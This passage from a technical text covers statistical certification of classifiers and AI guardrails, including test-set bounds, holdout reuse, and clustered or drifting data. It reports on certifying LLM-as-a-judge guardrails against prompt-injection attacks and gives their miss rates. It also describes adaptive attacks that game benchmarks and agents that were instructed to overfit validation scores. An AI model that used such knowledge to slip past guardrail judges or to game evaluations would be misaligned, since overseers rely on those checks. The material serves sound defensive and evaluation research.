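The comparison depends strongly on Δ. By the same formula, the gate accepts about 40,000 safe changes if Δ is 3, and if Δ is 5 it accepts about 600,000, which is more than the verifier does. Scrivens cites measured values between 0.06 and 0.09 for three physical systems, where the classifier would do even worse than in the headline figure. But some of the better reachability networks have miss and false-alarm rates of 0.2% each, which corresponds to a Δ of about 5.8. Such a classifier could accept at most about 840,000 safe changes,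 if its scores followed bell curves out to probabilities of one in a million. Checking that assumption would take millions of labels.

The argument also assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere in the features that the classifier sees. Scrivens says that the argument fails if the two kinds are perfectly separable and may fail if the possible changes form a discrete set. He adds that a classifier may still be useful enough over short deployments of around 100 steps. The verifier doesn't meet the overlap assumption. It accepts a change if the new parameters lie within a certain distance of ones already proved safe, so it is a classifier whose only feature is that distance, and there are no unsafe changes close to the proved parameters. The result therefore limits gates whose features mix safe and unsafe changes, whether or not they are called classifiers.

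The verifier's zero error rate also depends on a valid limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes with its parameters. The permitted distance is the safety margin divided by this limit. For the language model GPT-2, Scrivens estimated the limit from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. All 50 changes sampled within the permitted distance were safe, which on its own supports an error bound of 5.8%.

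## Testing many classifiers on the same data

A test-set bound applies to one classifier, fixed before anyone sees the test labels. But engineers usually train dozens of networks, try several cut-offs or rewrite a guardrail's prompt, and keep the version that does best on the test set. That version's score is partly due to luck, and the Clopper–Pearson formula does not correct for the selection.

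### Choosing from a fixed list

As with training data, picking the best of many candidates makes a false bound likely. If an engineer tests 100 classifiers on the same 299 inputs, and each has a true error rate just above 1% and makes mistakes independently of the others, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one makes no errors and gets a false bound of 1%. Tuning the cut-off of a single network on the test set has the same effect, because every cut-off defines a different classifier.

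If the engineer lists the M candidates before seeing the labels, dividing δ by M repairs the problem, as it did for training data. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, the error-free sample for a 1% bound rises from 299 to

ln(100/0.05) / ( −ln(0.99) ) = 757.

Testing a list of a million candidate classifiers takes only 1,673 inputs. For Phan and colleagues' 48 sequential tests, dividing the 1% failure probability by 48 would have raised the number of error-free states needed to pass each test from 2,291 to about 4,220.

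The correction is stricter than necessary when the candidates resemble one another. If all 100 networks err on the same inputs, the chance of any false bound is near 0.05%, not 5%, but an engineer can seldom prove that the errors overlap this way. An engineer can avoid correcting for all 100 networks by choosing the best one on one sample and testing it alone on 299 fresh inputs. This allows only one attempt. Allowing up to three attempts, each with its own fresh sample, requires 408 inputs per attempt.

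### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) extends the fixed list to any settings an engineer can adjust after training, such as cut-offs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the method in terms of risk, the average loss on a fresh input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the true error rate. The engineer fixes a finite list of settings and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit, correcting for the number of tests. The engineer can safely use any setting for which the test rejects this hypothesis. If there are none, the method returns nothing.

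Suppose an engineer tests a guardrail that may miss at most 5% of unsafe inputs, using 1,000 labelled unsafe inputs and δ = 5%. A single cut-off, fixed in advance, passes if it misses at most 38 of them. If the engineer wants to choose among 20 cut-offs, each passes only if it misses at most 31.

Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order avoids even this penalty. The engineer starts with the most cautious cut-off, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can certify a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This works well for cut-offs because a laxer one can only add misses, so the good ones come first.

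*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the corrected version to rules for releasing models, each of which sets how many benchmark tests a candidate must pass. Each rule on a shortlist of 20 gets two bounds, one on how often it releases a bad model and one on how often it releases a good one. Suppose bad candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, the rule releases at least 30% of the good ones, and 99% of released models must be good. Certification then requires testing about 221,000 bad candidates, with none released. A single rule would need about 122,000, so choosing from 20 rules less than doubles the number required. The number is large mostly because good models are rare.

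An auditor may face the reverse problem. A vendor asserts that some cut-off on a published menu lets its classifier answer 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors, and the auditor has to show that every cut-off fails. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, point out that this needs no division of δ. If the vendor is right, one particular cut-off meets the standard, and a false refutation requires an error in the test of that one. A richer menu still costs labels, because some bad rule is likely to look good by luck. For menus that accept up to K separate ranges of the score, the sample size grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

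K × (1 − κ) / ( κ × γ² ),

where κ is the share of inputs that the classifier must answer and γ is the margin by which every rule misses the standard. This holds for small margins and large menus.

### When each candidate depends on earlier results

When an engineer retrains a network after seeing its test score, the next network depends on the test labels through that score, so there is no list of classifiers fixed in advance to correct for. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2014) began the formal study of such adaptive choices.

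A correction for the number of classifiers tested can fail after a single adaptive step, in which test results are used to build a new classifier. Suppose the labels in a two-class problem are coin tosses, so that every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. An engineer scores 400 random classifiers on 1,000 test inputs, reverses the answers of each one that scores below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and these small advantages add up in the vote, so the combined classifier scores about 69% on the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for 401 classifiers, gives a bound of 6.7 percentage points on the gap between test and true accuracy, but the actual gap is 19. The correction fails because it assumes that all the classifiers were chosen before testing, and the last one was built from the test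 results. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in 2015.

The gap in this example grows roughly as √(M/n) for M scored classifiers and n test inputs, so keeping it small requires n to grow in proportion to M. Testing each classifier on its own fresh inputs requires about as much data. The evaluator can reduce this requirement by adding random noise to every score. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points hides most of the sampling fluctuation, which is only 1.6 points, and the same attack reaches about 56%. The gap then grows as √M/(σn), so n needs to grow only in proportion to √M.

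The square root is still far more than the logarithm that a fixed list needs. For 10,000 classifiers, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. On a fixed list, each classifier's score is affected only by its own chance error, whereas an engineer who chooses classifiers adaptively can combine the chance errors of all the earlier ones. A better method can't avoid the square root in the worst case. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

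### The reusable holdout and Guess-and-Check

Real engineers are seldom adversaries, and most of their classifiers don't overfit badly. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues takes advantage of this by revealing almost nothing when all is well. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the engineer and the holdout set:

1. The engineer trains a classifier on the training set and submits it.
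2. The algorithm compares its error rates on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training error rate. The engineer learns only that the two agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout error rate plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

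The proof uses differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms whose output distribution barely changes when one data point changes. A classifier built from such outputs cannot depend much on any single holdout input. The number of classifiers may grow exponentially with n, provided at most about n² of them overfit.

The constants are less attractive. For 100 classifiers, a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a budget of 1 and δ = 5%, their theorem asks for about 1.4 million holdout inputs. Fresh pieces of 415 inputs for each classifier would take 41,500. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that worst-case bounds often fail to beat this simple splitting, and designed Guess-and-Check to improve on it:

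1. The engineer splits the data at random into a guess set and a holdout set.
2. For each classifier, any method at all uses the guess set to propose an error rate and a margin τ.
3. The algorithm computes the holdout error rate and a valid margin τₕ for it.
4. If the two rates differ by at most τ − τₕ, the algorithm releases the guess. The engineer learns only that the check succeeded.
5. Otherwise the algorithm releases the holdout rate, rounded to a coarse grid, and records a failure.

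The margin in step 3 comes from a share of δ. For the i-th classifier after f failures the share is

δᵢ = δ × cᵢ₋₁ × c_f / ν, with cⱼ = 6 / ( π² (j + 1)² ),

where ν counts the different sequences of answers that the engineer could have received so far. Once the sequence of answers is given, the next classifier no longer depends on the holdout set in any other way, so a union bound over all possible sequences restores the guarantee.

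While every check succeeds, ν is 1 and reusing the holdout set requires relatively few extra inputs. Bounding the error of the 100th classifier at 1% then takes 1,314 error-free holdout inputs, compared with 757 for a fixed list of 100 classifiers. If one earlier check failed and its answer was given to the nearest percentage point, ν is multiplied by 99 × 100 and the requirement rises to about 2,370.

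Rogers and colleagues tested the method with up to 40,000 queries, most random and a few designed to overfit. It answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for Gaussian noise allowed, and it outperformed data splitting with about 2,000 or more data points. In one run with 30,000 data points, only 4 of 40,000 checks failed.

### Certified prompts for guardrail judges

A general-purpose language model can act as a guardrail if its system prompt, its standing instructions, tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models don't reveal a score, so the engineer has no cut-off to adjust and can only change the prompt. Jawad and colleagues, in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, compare two procedures for finding the prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs while keeping the miss rate on attacks below a target.

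The first, CPS, applies Learn-then-Test to a fixed list of 20 prompts, which an automatic optimiser writes from training data. CPS uses separate certification data to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on each prompt's miss rate. Each bound has a failure probability of 0.5%, so δ is 10% across all 20 prompts. CPS then picks the prompt that passes the most harmless inputs among those whose bound meets the target.

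The second, CRISP, is adaptive. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites a certified prompt so that it blocks fewer harmless inputs, and an uncertified prompt so that it misses fewer attacks. The examples shown to the model come only from the training data. Guess-and-Check supplies each new prompt's bound, and its restricted answers are the only information about the certification attacks that the search uses. The harmless certification examples are not used until the final choice.

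The table gives miss rates on untouched test data for CPS and then CRISP, with two judge models. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in documents, and Deepset contains attacks typed by the user.

| Judge and dataset | Target 10% | Target 20% | Target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 6% / 2% | 12% / 11% | 25% / 20% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | none / 2% | 5% / 13% | 16% / 11% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | none / 1% | none / 14% | 17% / 18% |
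| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | none / 4% | 9% / 5% | 15% / 9% |

Every certified prompt met its target. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings, while CPS found none in four of them. The difficulty was partly due to the amount of data. Deepset had only 149 attacks for certification, so a prompt in CPS's pool could be certified as meeting the 10% target only if it missed at most five of them, or 3.4%. On BIPIA, prompts from ordinary optimisers, which maximise average performance, missed between 15% and 40% of attacks.

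A stricter target also blocks more harmless inputs. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt passed 58% of harmless inputs at the 10% target and 86% at the 20% target. In two other tasks, detecting leaked system prompts and disclosed personal data, both procedures met a 30% target, with miss rates between 8% and 22%.

One split of the data is weak evidence for a 90% guarantee, so Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA splits 50 times. With a target miss rate of 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 met the target on test data. With a 30% target, all 50 did. The mean miss rates were 9% and 15%, so the certificates were conservative. The redraws came from one pool of examples, so they don't test the guarantee on new kinds of attack.

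### How much overfitting happens in practice

Early studies found less overfitting to public benchmarks than the worst case suggests, even though thousands of researchers adjust their models to the same test sets. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy on the new ImageNet set was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models that had improved most on the old test set also did better on the new one. If researchers had mainly fitted the old test images, those gains should have disappeared. The drop more likely occurred because the new images were somewhat harder. In the same year Roelofs and colleagues studied over 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform, comparing public leaderboards, which competitors could consult throughout, with final rankings on separate data. They found little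 sign of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt offered one explanation in 2015. Their Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. For a fixed accuracy of the published scores, the test set it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score behave much as if they were using this mechanism.

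Another explanation is that successful models have short descriptions, which limits overfitting for the same reason as in the training-set bounds. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI research agents on eight tasks. One agent improved a model by consulting validation scores. Another compressed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A new agent rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data, with no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model performed within 5% of the original or better.

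This supports the explanation but gives only a weak guarantee. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation inputs, their bound for a 32-token prompt allows a gap of about 19 percentage points, and it covers only the rebuilt model. They got a stronger guarantee by limiting what the first agent saw to one bit per submission, "improved" or "not improved". With 50 submissions and seven improvements, the agent could have received about 14 million different sequences of answers, and the bound allows a gap of 4.7 points. Agents with this feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

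Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Checking whether each result survived compression into a 128-token prompt flagged all 38, but also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

### Feedback that keeps reuse safe and feedback that breaks it

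Systems that repeatedly modify themselves can submit thousands of versions, so they need a guarantee more than human researchers do. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Their method, REUSE, reveals only which change it adopts, if any, and divides δ over all possible histories of these decisions. By round 200, there are about 81 trillion possible histories with five adoptions. With their allocation, detecting an improvement of a given size after such a history takes roughly five times as many test inputs as it would if all 1,600 changes had been fixed in advance. Across their experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes adopted by competing methods were not real improvements. None of REUSE's adopted changes had this problem, and its final performance was within 0.04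 percentage points of the best.

A series of valid decisions can still produce a bad result if each version is compared only with the one before. Suppose a team accepts any update to a guardrail that raises its average score and does not lower its score on any category of harm by more than 2 percentage points. Ten updates could lower the score on one category by 20 points. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, saw such losses when a language model repeatedly edited a prompt. Without any check on categories, one category declined badly at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. When they compared every category with its starting level or its best level so far, this happened in none of 30 runs.

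Reporting scores on many criteria brings back the statistical problem that the Ladder avoids. Few submissions set a record on a single overall score, but when users can weight many criteria as they like, many more submissions can be best under some weighting, and each record reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows as the logarithm of the number of submissions M. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of ln M, the required size grows as √M. This remains true if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately the best.

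They then attacked four language model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two existing models, and the final submission combined the rules that had done well. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. They counted the final submission as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. This happened in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task-by-task results. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%.

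Publishing results only when they improved on earlier ones by a clear margin reduced false winners, but less so for task-by-task results than for overall scores. With a margin of half a percentage point on another benchmark, HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate was 8.4% for overall scores and 66.8% for task-by-task results. Larger margins lowered the rate further but also began to hide real improvements. These results come from deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same harm.

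## Samples that are not independent

Like the Clopper–Pearson bound, the corrections for reusing a test set assume that its inputs are drawn independently. Test data in verification often break this assumption. A simulated car may pass through ten nearly identical states every second, and a network that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the next. One patient in intensive care may set off dozens of alarms, all from the same heart and the same sensor. If a team writes 20 attack templates and fills each with 50 different names, it has 1,000 prompts, but a guardrail that fails on one version of a template will tend to fail on the others.

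### What copies do to a bound

Suppose an engineer tests a network on 30 independent states, finds no errors, and duplicates the data so that each state appears ten times. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate for the 300 rows, but the correct bound for the 30 independent states is 9.5%. If the true error rate is 1%, 30 random states contain no errors 74% of the time, so about three in four such tests produce a false bound, although the stated failure probability is 5%.

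Copying each of 30 test rows ten times to make 300 leaves the empirical error rate unchanged. That rate still varies between test sets as much as a rate from 30 rows, but the formula allows only for the smaller variation of a rate from 300 independent rows.

Real data fall somewhere between exact copies and independent rows. A cluster is a group of rows from one trajectory, patient or template. The within-cluster correlation ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if the clusters do not differ, and 1 if the classifier gets every cluster either entirely right or entirely wrong. In a cluster of m rows, each row adds its own variance to the error count, and each row's correlation with the m − 1 others adds (m − 1) × ρ times as much again. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by

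design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and n rows carry as much information as n divided by the design effect. For the copied file, m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the effective sample size is 300/10 = 30.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, work through a less extreme case with 600 short segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, and ρ = 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the effective sample size is 600/12.4, or about 48. If a classifier makes no errors on the 600 segments, the 95% bound depends heavily on whether the engineer uses 600 or 48 as the sample size.

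| Sample size in the formula | Bound with no errors |
|---|---|
| 600 segments | 0.50% |
| 48.4 effective segments | 6.0% |
| 30 people | 9.5% |

More segments from the same people hardly increase the effective sample size. With 100 segments from each, or 3,000 in all, it rises only to 49.7, and it can never exceed 30/0.6 = 50. Anglin makes the same point for a team that can label 400 texts, with ρ = 0.1 and a classifier that is right 90% of the time. The 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate if each author supplies ten texts, and 9.3 points if each supplies 50.

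Whether rows are independent depends on how the analyst draws them, not only on how alike they are. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from a simulated population, ignoring who wrote them, intervals that made no allowance for clustering contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Such a sample supports a bound for that population of texts. If the classifier will later be used on texts by new authors, the sampling unit is the author, and the bound has to reflect the number of authors sampled.

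### Why the effective sample size gives no guarantee

A Clopper–Pearson bound computed from clustered errors is not exact, because the number of errors does not follow a binomial distribution with 48.4 trials or any other number of trials. Adjusting the sample size by the design effect matches only the variance of the error count, but the bound depends on the probability of very low counts.

If the engineer knew ρ, this mismatch could be small. In the example with 30 people, suppose the true error rate is 6.0%, at the bound. No matter how the errors are arranged within the clusters, the chance of a test with no errors is at most about 5.3%, slightly above the stated 5%.

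But the engineer rarely knows ρ and has to assume a value, because ρ can't be estimated from an error-free test, which has no errors to compare within and between clusters. If the engineer assumes 0.3 when ρ is really 0.6, the effective sample size comes out at about 90 and the bound at 3.3%, and the chance that the bound is false can reach about 20%. Because of this risk, and because ρ differs from person to person, Baygin and colleagues consider it safer to use the number of clusters as the sample size when the classifier will be used on new people.

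### Counting clusters instead of rows

The number of clusters can supply an exact bound if the analyst records one result per cluster. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, do this for filters that decide which documents people will review. To find out whether a filter is brittle, they take relevant documents, generate variants of each, such as paraphrases and misspellings, and treat the variants of one document as a cluster. They then count failures in two ways:

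- A cluster fails if the filter misses any of its variants.
- The analyst draws one variant at random from each cluster, and the cluster fails if the filter misses that one.

Because the documents are independent, both counts follow a binomial distribution exactly, however similar the variants are. With 300 clusters, no failures and a 2.5% chance that the bound is wrong, the upper bound is 1.22%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the average share of missed variants, would add 7.8 percentage points to the observed share.

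The first count bounds the probability that a cluster contains any error, which tends to grow with cluster size. The second bounds the average error rate when every cluster has equal weight. Suppose the classifier gets one segment wrong for each of two of the 30 people. Two of the 30 clusters have then failed, which gives a bound of 19.5%, although only two of the 600 segments are wrong. If the engineer instead draws one segment per person, the draw will most likely miss both errors, and the bound is then 9.5%.

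Either way, the engineer gives up labels to get an exact guarantee. Using one segment per person leaves 570 of the 600 labels unused. Equal weighting can also measure the wrong error rate. If one patient produces half of all alarms, a test with one alarm per patient measures the error rate for a typical patient, which may be far from the error rate for a typical alarm.

### Intervals that allow for clustering

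Other methods use every row and estimate the effect of clustering from the data. To compute a cluster-robust interval, the analyst takes the difference between each row's result and the overall average, adds up these differences within each cluster, and sums the squares of the totals. If the errors in a cluster tend to occur together, its total is large and the interval widens. The method requires neither a value for ρ nor a model of how rows within a cluster depend on one another.

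In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) tested such intervals on 50, 100 or 200 simulated clusters of 100 to 300 rows each. They generated the dependence from hidden variables with a correlation of 0.8. In one version, all rows in a cluster were equally correlated, and in the other, the correlation decreased with the distance between rows. Anglin's simulations had 5 to 50 authors with about 30 texts each, a true rate of 90% and ρ of about 0.11. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

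| Simulation | Ignoring clusters | Allowing for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, equal correlation | 18–45% | 91–95% |
| Hong and colleagues, fading correlation | 74–93% | 93–96% |
| Anglin, 5 to 50 authors | about 65% | 94.7% (at 20 authors) |

In the equal-correlation runs with 50 clusters and a true sensitivity of 70%, the estimate had a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.6. Coverage of the cluster-robust intervals was lowest with 50 clusters and approached 95% as the number of clusters grew, because the theory behind them assumes many clusters.

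Anglin's figure of 94.7% comes from a different correction. She estimates ρ, computes the effective sample size, and uses it in an ordinary interval. With 20 authors, adjusting for ρ alone gave 93.0% coverage, because that is too few authors to estimate the variation between them well. She therefore also multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where z is the normal quantile, 1.96, and t is the larger quantile of Student's t distribution for that number of authors. This reduces the effective sample size by 12% with 20 authors and by half with five. Resampling whole authors, a common form of bootstrap, reached only 91.7% coverage with 20 authors, even after she added a fictitious author with one right and one wrong answer to stabilize it. Resampling authors and then texts within each author raised coverage to 94.7%.

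These simulations cover classifiers with 70% to 90% accuracy. When errors are rare, the cluster-robust interval fails in the same way as the normal approximation. If the test finds no errors, every cluster total is zero and the interval has zero width. The theory of Hong and colleagues excludes this case by assumption.

A Bayesian hierarchical model still gives a sensible interval when the test finds no errors. It assumes that each cluster's accuracy varies around an overall accuracy, and that there is enough data to estimate how much. Bowyer and colleagues compared such a model with cluster-adjusted normal intervals on small simulated benchmarks in which questions shared a passage of text. Only the hierarchical model reached the right coverage at every sample size. But the comparison favours that model, because they simulated the data from the same model and priors that they used for the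 analysis.

When errors are rare, the prior for the scatter largely determines the result. For the 30 people with 20 error-free segments each, the priors of Bowyer and colleagues give an upper bound of about 6%, while a prior that puts ρ near zero gives 0.5%. The data are not enough to determine which prior is right.

### Intensive-care alarms without patient identities

All these repairs require the analyst to know which rows belong together. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, had only part of this information. The public dataset they used contains 5,037 expert-labelled alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be life-threatening, and 71% of the alarms were false. A network estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine, and a rule then keeps the alarm, suppresses it or defers it to a person.

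Syed and Yasaei use Learn-then-Test to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the suppressed alarms are genuine. They trained three networks and tested the certified rules on 482 further alarms. Each rule suppressed between 256 and 265 alarms, of which one to three were genuine. On average, the rules suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms.

The 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings, about 2.2 per recording. Alarms from one recording share a patient, a device and measuring conditions, so the certificate's independence assumption does not hold exactly. The dataset has no patient identifiers, and one patient may have several recordings, so nobody can compute a bound that counts patients instead of alarms. Syed and Yasaei kept each recording entirely in one part of the data, but they could not do the same for patients. If some patients appear in both the training and the test data,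 the network may have learned peculiarities of their heartbeats, and its error rate on new patients may be higher than its test error rate.

To check how much the recordings matter, they drew whole recordings at random with replacement 2,000 times and recomputed the share of genuine alarms among the suppressed ones. This changed none of the decisions to certify. They present it as a sensitivity analysis, not a second certificate, for three reasons. The bootstrap is approximate. After the correction for 885 candidate rules, the relevant tail has a probability of about 0.006%, so on average only 0.11 of the 2,000 resamples fall in it. And if no suppressed alarm is genuine, every resample also contains none, even if there were only a few alarms.

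A rough calculation shows that whether the error bound stays below the 5% limit can depend on the missing identities. In the worst of the three runs, 3 of 259 suppressed alarms were genuine, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0% if the alarms are independent. If alarms from one recording are always all genuine or all false, and the suppressed alarms come in groups of 2.23, the average for the dataset, the effective sample size falls to 116 and the bound rises to about 4.5%. If the groups are instead patients with five suppressed alarms each, the bound is about 7.6%. The test data are consistent with both assumptions.

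### One long trajectory

A single long trajectory has no separate clusters to count. Every state depends on the one before it, but the dependence usually fades with time, a property called mixing. For the variance of an average, the effective sample size of a run of n states is about

n / ( 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …) ),

where ρₖ is the correlation between errors k steps apart. Suppose an engineer records 100,000 states of a car at ten per second, nearly three hours of driving, and the correlation falls by 5% with each step. The sum in the brackets is 19, the divisor is 39, and the run is worth about 2,564 independent states. As with clusters, putting that number into the Clopper–Pearson formula is only an approximation.

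A real guarantee needs a stronger measure of dependence, the mixing coefficient β(a). It is the most by which the probability of any event that involves both the past and the future from a steps ahead can differ from its value if the two were independent. The engineer keeps one state in every a and discards the rest, which leaves μ = n/a states. Replacing them with truly independent states would change the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1) × β(a). Since "the bound is false" is such an event, a Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the μ states with failure probability δ′ satisfies

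total failure probability ≤ δ′ + (μ − 1) × β(a).

Bin Yu developed this kind of argument for learning theory in 1994. The argument also assumes that the distribution of states stays the same throughout the run.

Suppose β(a) is at most 0.95^a. Keeping every 210th state leaves 476 states and adds just under 1% to the failure probability, so the engineer can set δ′ to 4% and keep the total within 5%. The table shows the bounds if the network makes no errors.

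| Treatment of 100,000 error-free states | States counted | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| All states as independent | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Effective sample size (approximate) | 2,564 | 0.12% |
| Every 210th state, if β(a) ≤ 0.95^a | 476 | 0.67% |
| Every 925th state, if β(a) ≤ 0.99^a | 108 | 2.9% |

The oracle labels only the states the engineer keeps, so the method wastes driving time but few labels. If labels are easy to get, the engineer can use more of the run by cutting it into blocks of 210 states, dropping every second block to leave gaps, and counting a block as failed if it contains any error. With 238 error-free blocks, the probability that a 21-second stretch contains an error is at most about 1.3%, and the error rate per state is no higher than that.

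The weak point is β(a), which engineers usually have to assume. If the true coefficient is 0.99^a and the engineer keeps every 210th state, the added term is about 58, which makes the bound useless because a probability never exceeds 1. The engineer may be unable to tell from the run that the assumed value is too small. Suppose a car spends half its life on dry roads and half on icy ones, and the conditions change on average once in a million steps. A run of 100,000 steps that starts on a dry road stays on dry roads about 90% of the time, and every correlation the engineer computes from such a run fades quickly. If the network makes no errors on dry roads and errs on 10% of icy states, its long-run error rate is 5%, but a run that stays on dry roads gives a bound of 0.67%.

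In 2015 Daniel Hsu, Aryeh Kontorovich and Csaba Szepesvári showed how to estimate the mixing time of a reversible Markov chain with finitely many states from one trajectory. The trajectory has to be long enough to visit even the rarest state. Physical systems with continuous variables seldom meet these conditions.

An engineer with a simulator can avoid the assumption by restarting the simulation. The same 100,000 steps are enough for 476 separate runs of 210 steps, each from a freshly drawn starting state. Picking one state at random from each run gives 476 independent states and an exact bound of 0.63%. That bound applies only to the states a car reaches in the first 21 seconds of a run, so the engineer has to choose starting states that resemble the situations the monitor will face.

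### Guarantees without exchangeability

Conformal prediction needs exchangeability, which a trajectory or a slowly changing stream of inputs violates. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues worked out in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, published in 2023, how much coverage this can cost. In their method the engineer gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent examples, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. The prediction set then contains the correct label with probability at least

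1 − ε − Σ wᵢ × dᵢ / ( 1 + Σ wᵢ ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of scores and its distribution after swapping example i with the new input. If the data are exchangeable, the swap does not change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

Suppose the data drift slowly, with dᵢ at most 0.0001 times the example's age in steps. With 999 calibration examples of equal weight, the loss is at most 5 percentage points, so a 95% target guarantees only 90%. If each example instead has 1% less weight than the next, more recent one, the loss is at most 1 point. This weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set to about 200. It also limits how high the target can be, because the new input always has a weight of 1 out of a total of 100. As a result, no label can be excluded when ε is below 1%.

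The engineer has to choose the weights without looking at the data, and cannot compute the dᵢ from the data without further assumptions. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how fast the system drifts, much as blocking depends on an assumption about mixing. The theorem is least useful when neighbouring scores are strongly dependent. Moving one score to a distant place in the sequence then produces a pattern that the system would almost never generate, so dᵢ can be close to 1 even if the system never changes.

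If the correct label arrives soon after each prediction, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021 needs no assumption about the data. It makes the prediction sets slightly larger after every miss and slightly smaller after every success, and over a long run the share of misses approaches ε. The guarantee covers only the average over the run, so the misses may all fall within one hour. A method that returned every label 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise would also meet a 95% target. The average also converges slowly. With a typical step size of 0.005, it takes about 200,000 labelled predictions to guarantee that the share of misses is within 0.1 percentage points of the target, and that margin is as large as the error rate of a good reachability network.

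## High-dimensional input spaces

For a given number of test errors, the test-set bound is the same whether the classifier takes three variables or the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 picture, even though learning and verification generally get harder as the number of variables grows. But the bound does not show where the errors lie. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an error region can have a tiny probability and still be close to nearly every input.

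### Covering the space

An engineer could test a grid of points to locate the errors. With ten values per variable, the grid has 1,000 points for cruise control and 10^29 for the helicopter, which has 29 variables. A network that takes a millisecond per point would need about 3 × 10^18 years to classify the helicopter grid, and the oracle would need far longer.

Random sampling also leaves the space sparsely covered. If each of the helicopter's 29 variables runs from 0 to 1, the nearest of 20,000 random training states typically lies at a distance of about 1 or more from a new state, so there was little nearby data for the nearest-neighbour rule to use. Neural networks generalise better, but they also need more data as inputs are added. When Phan and colleagues added model parameters as inputs without enlarging the training set, accuracy fell.

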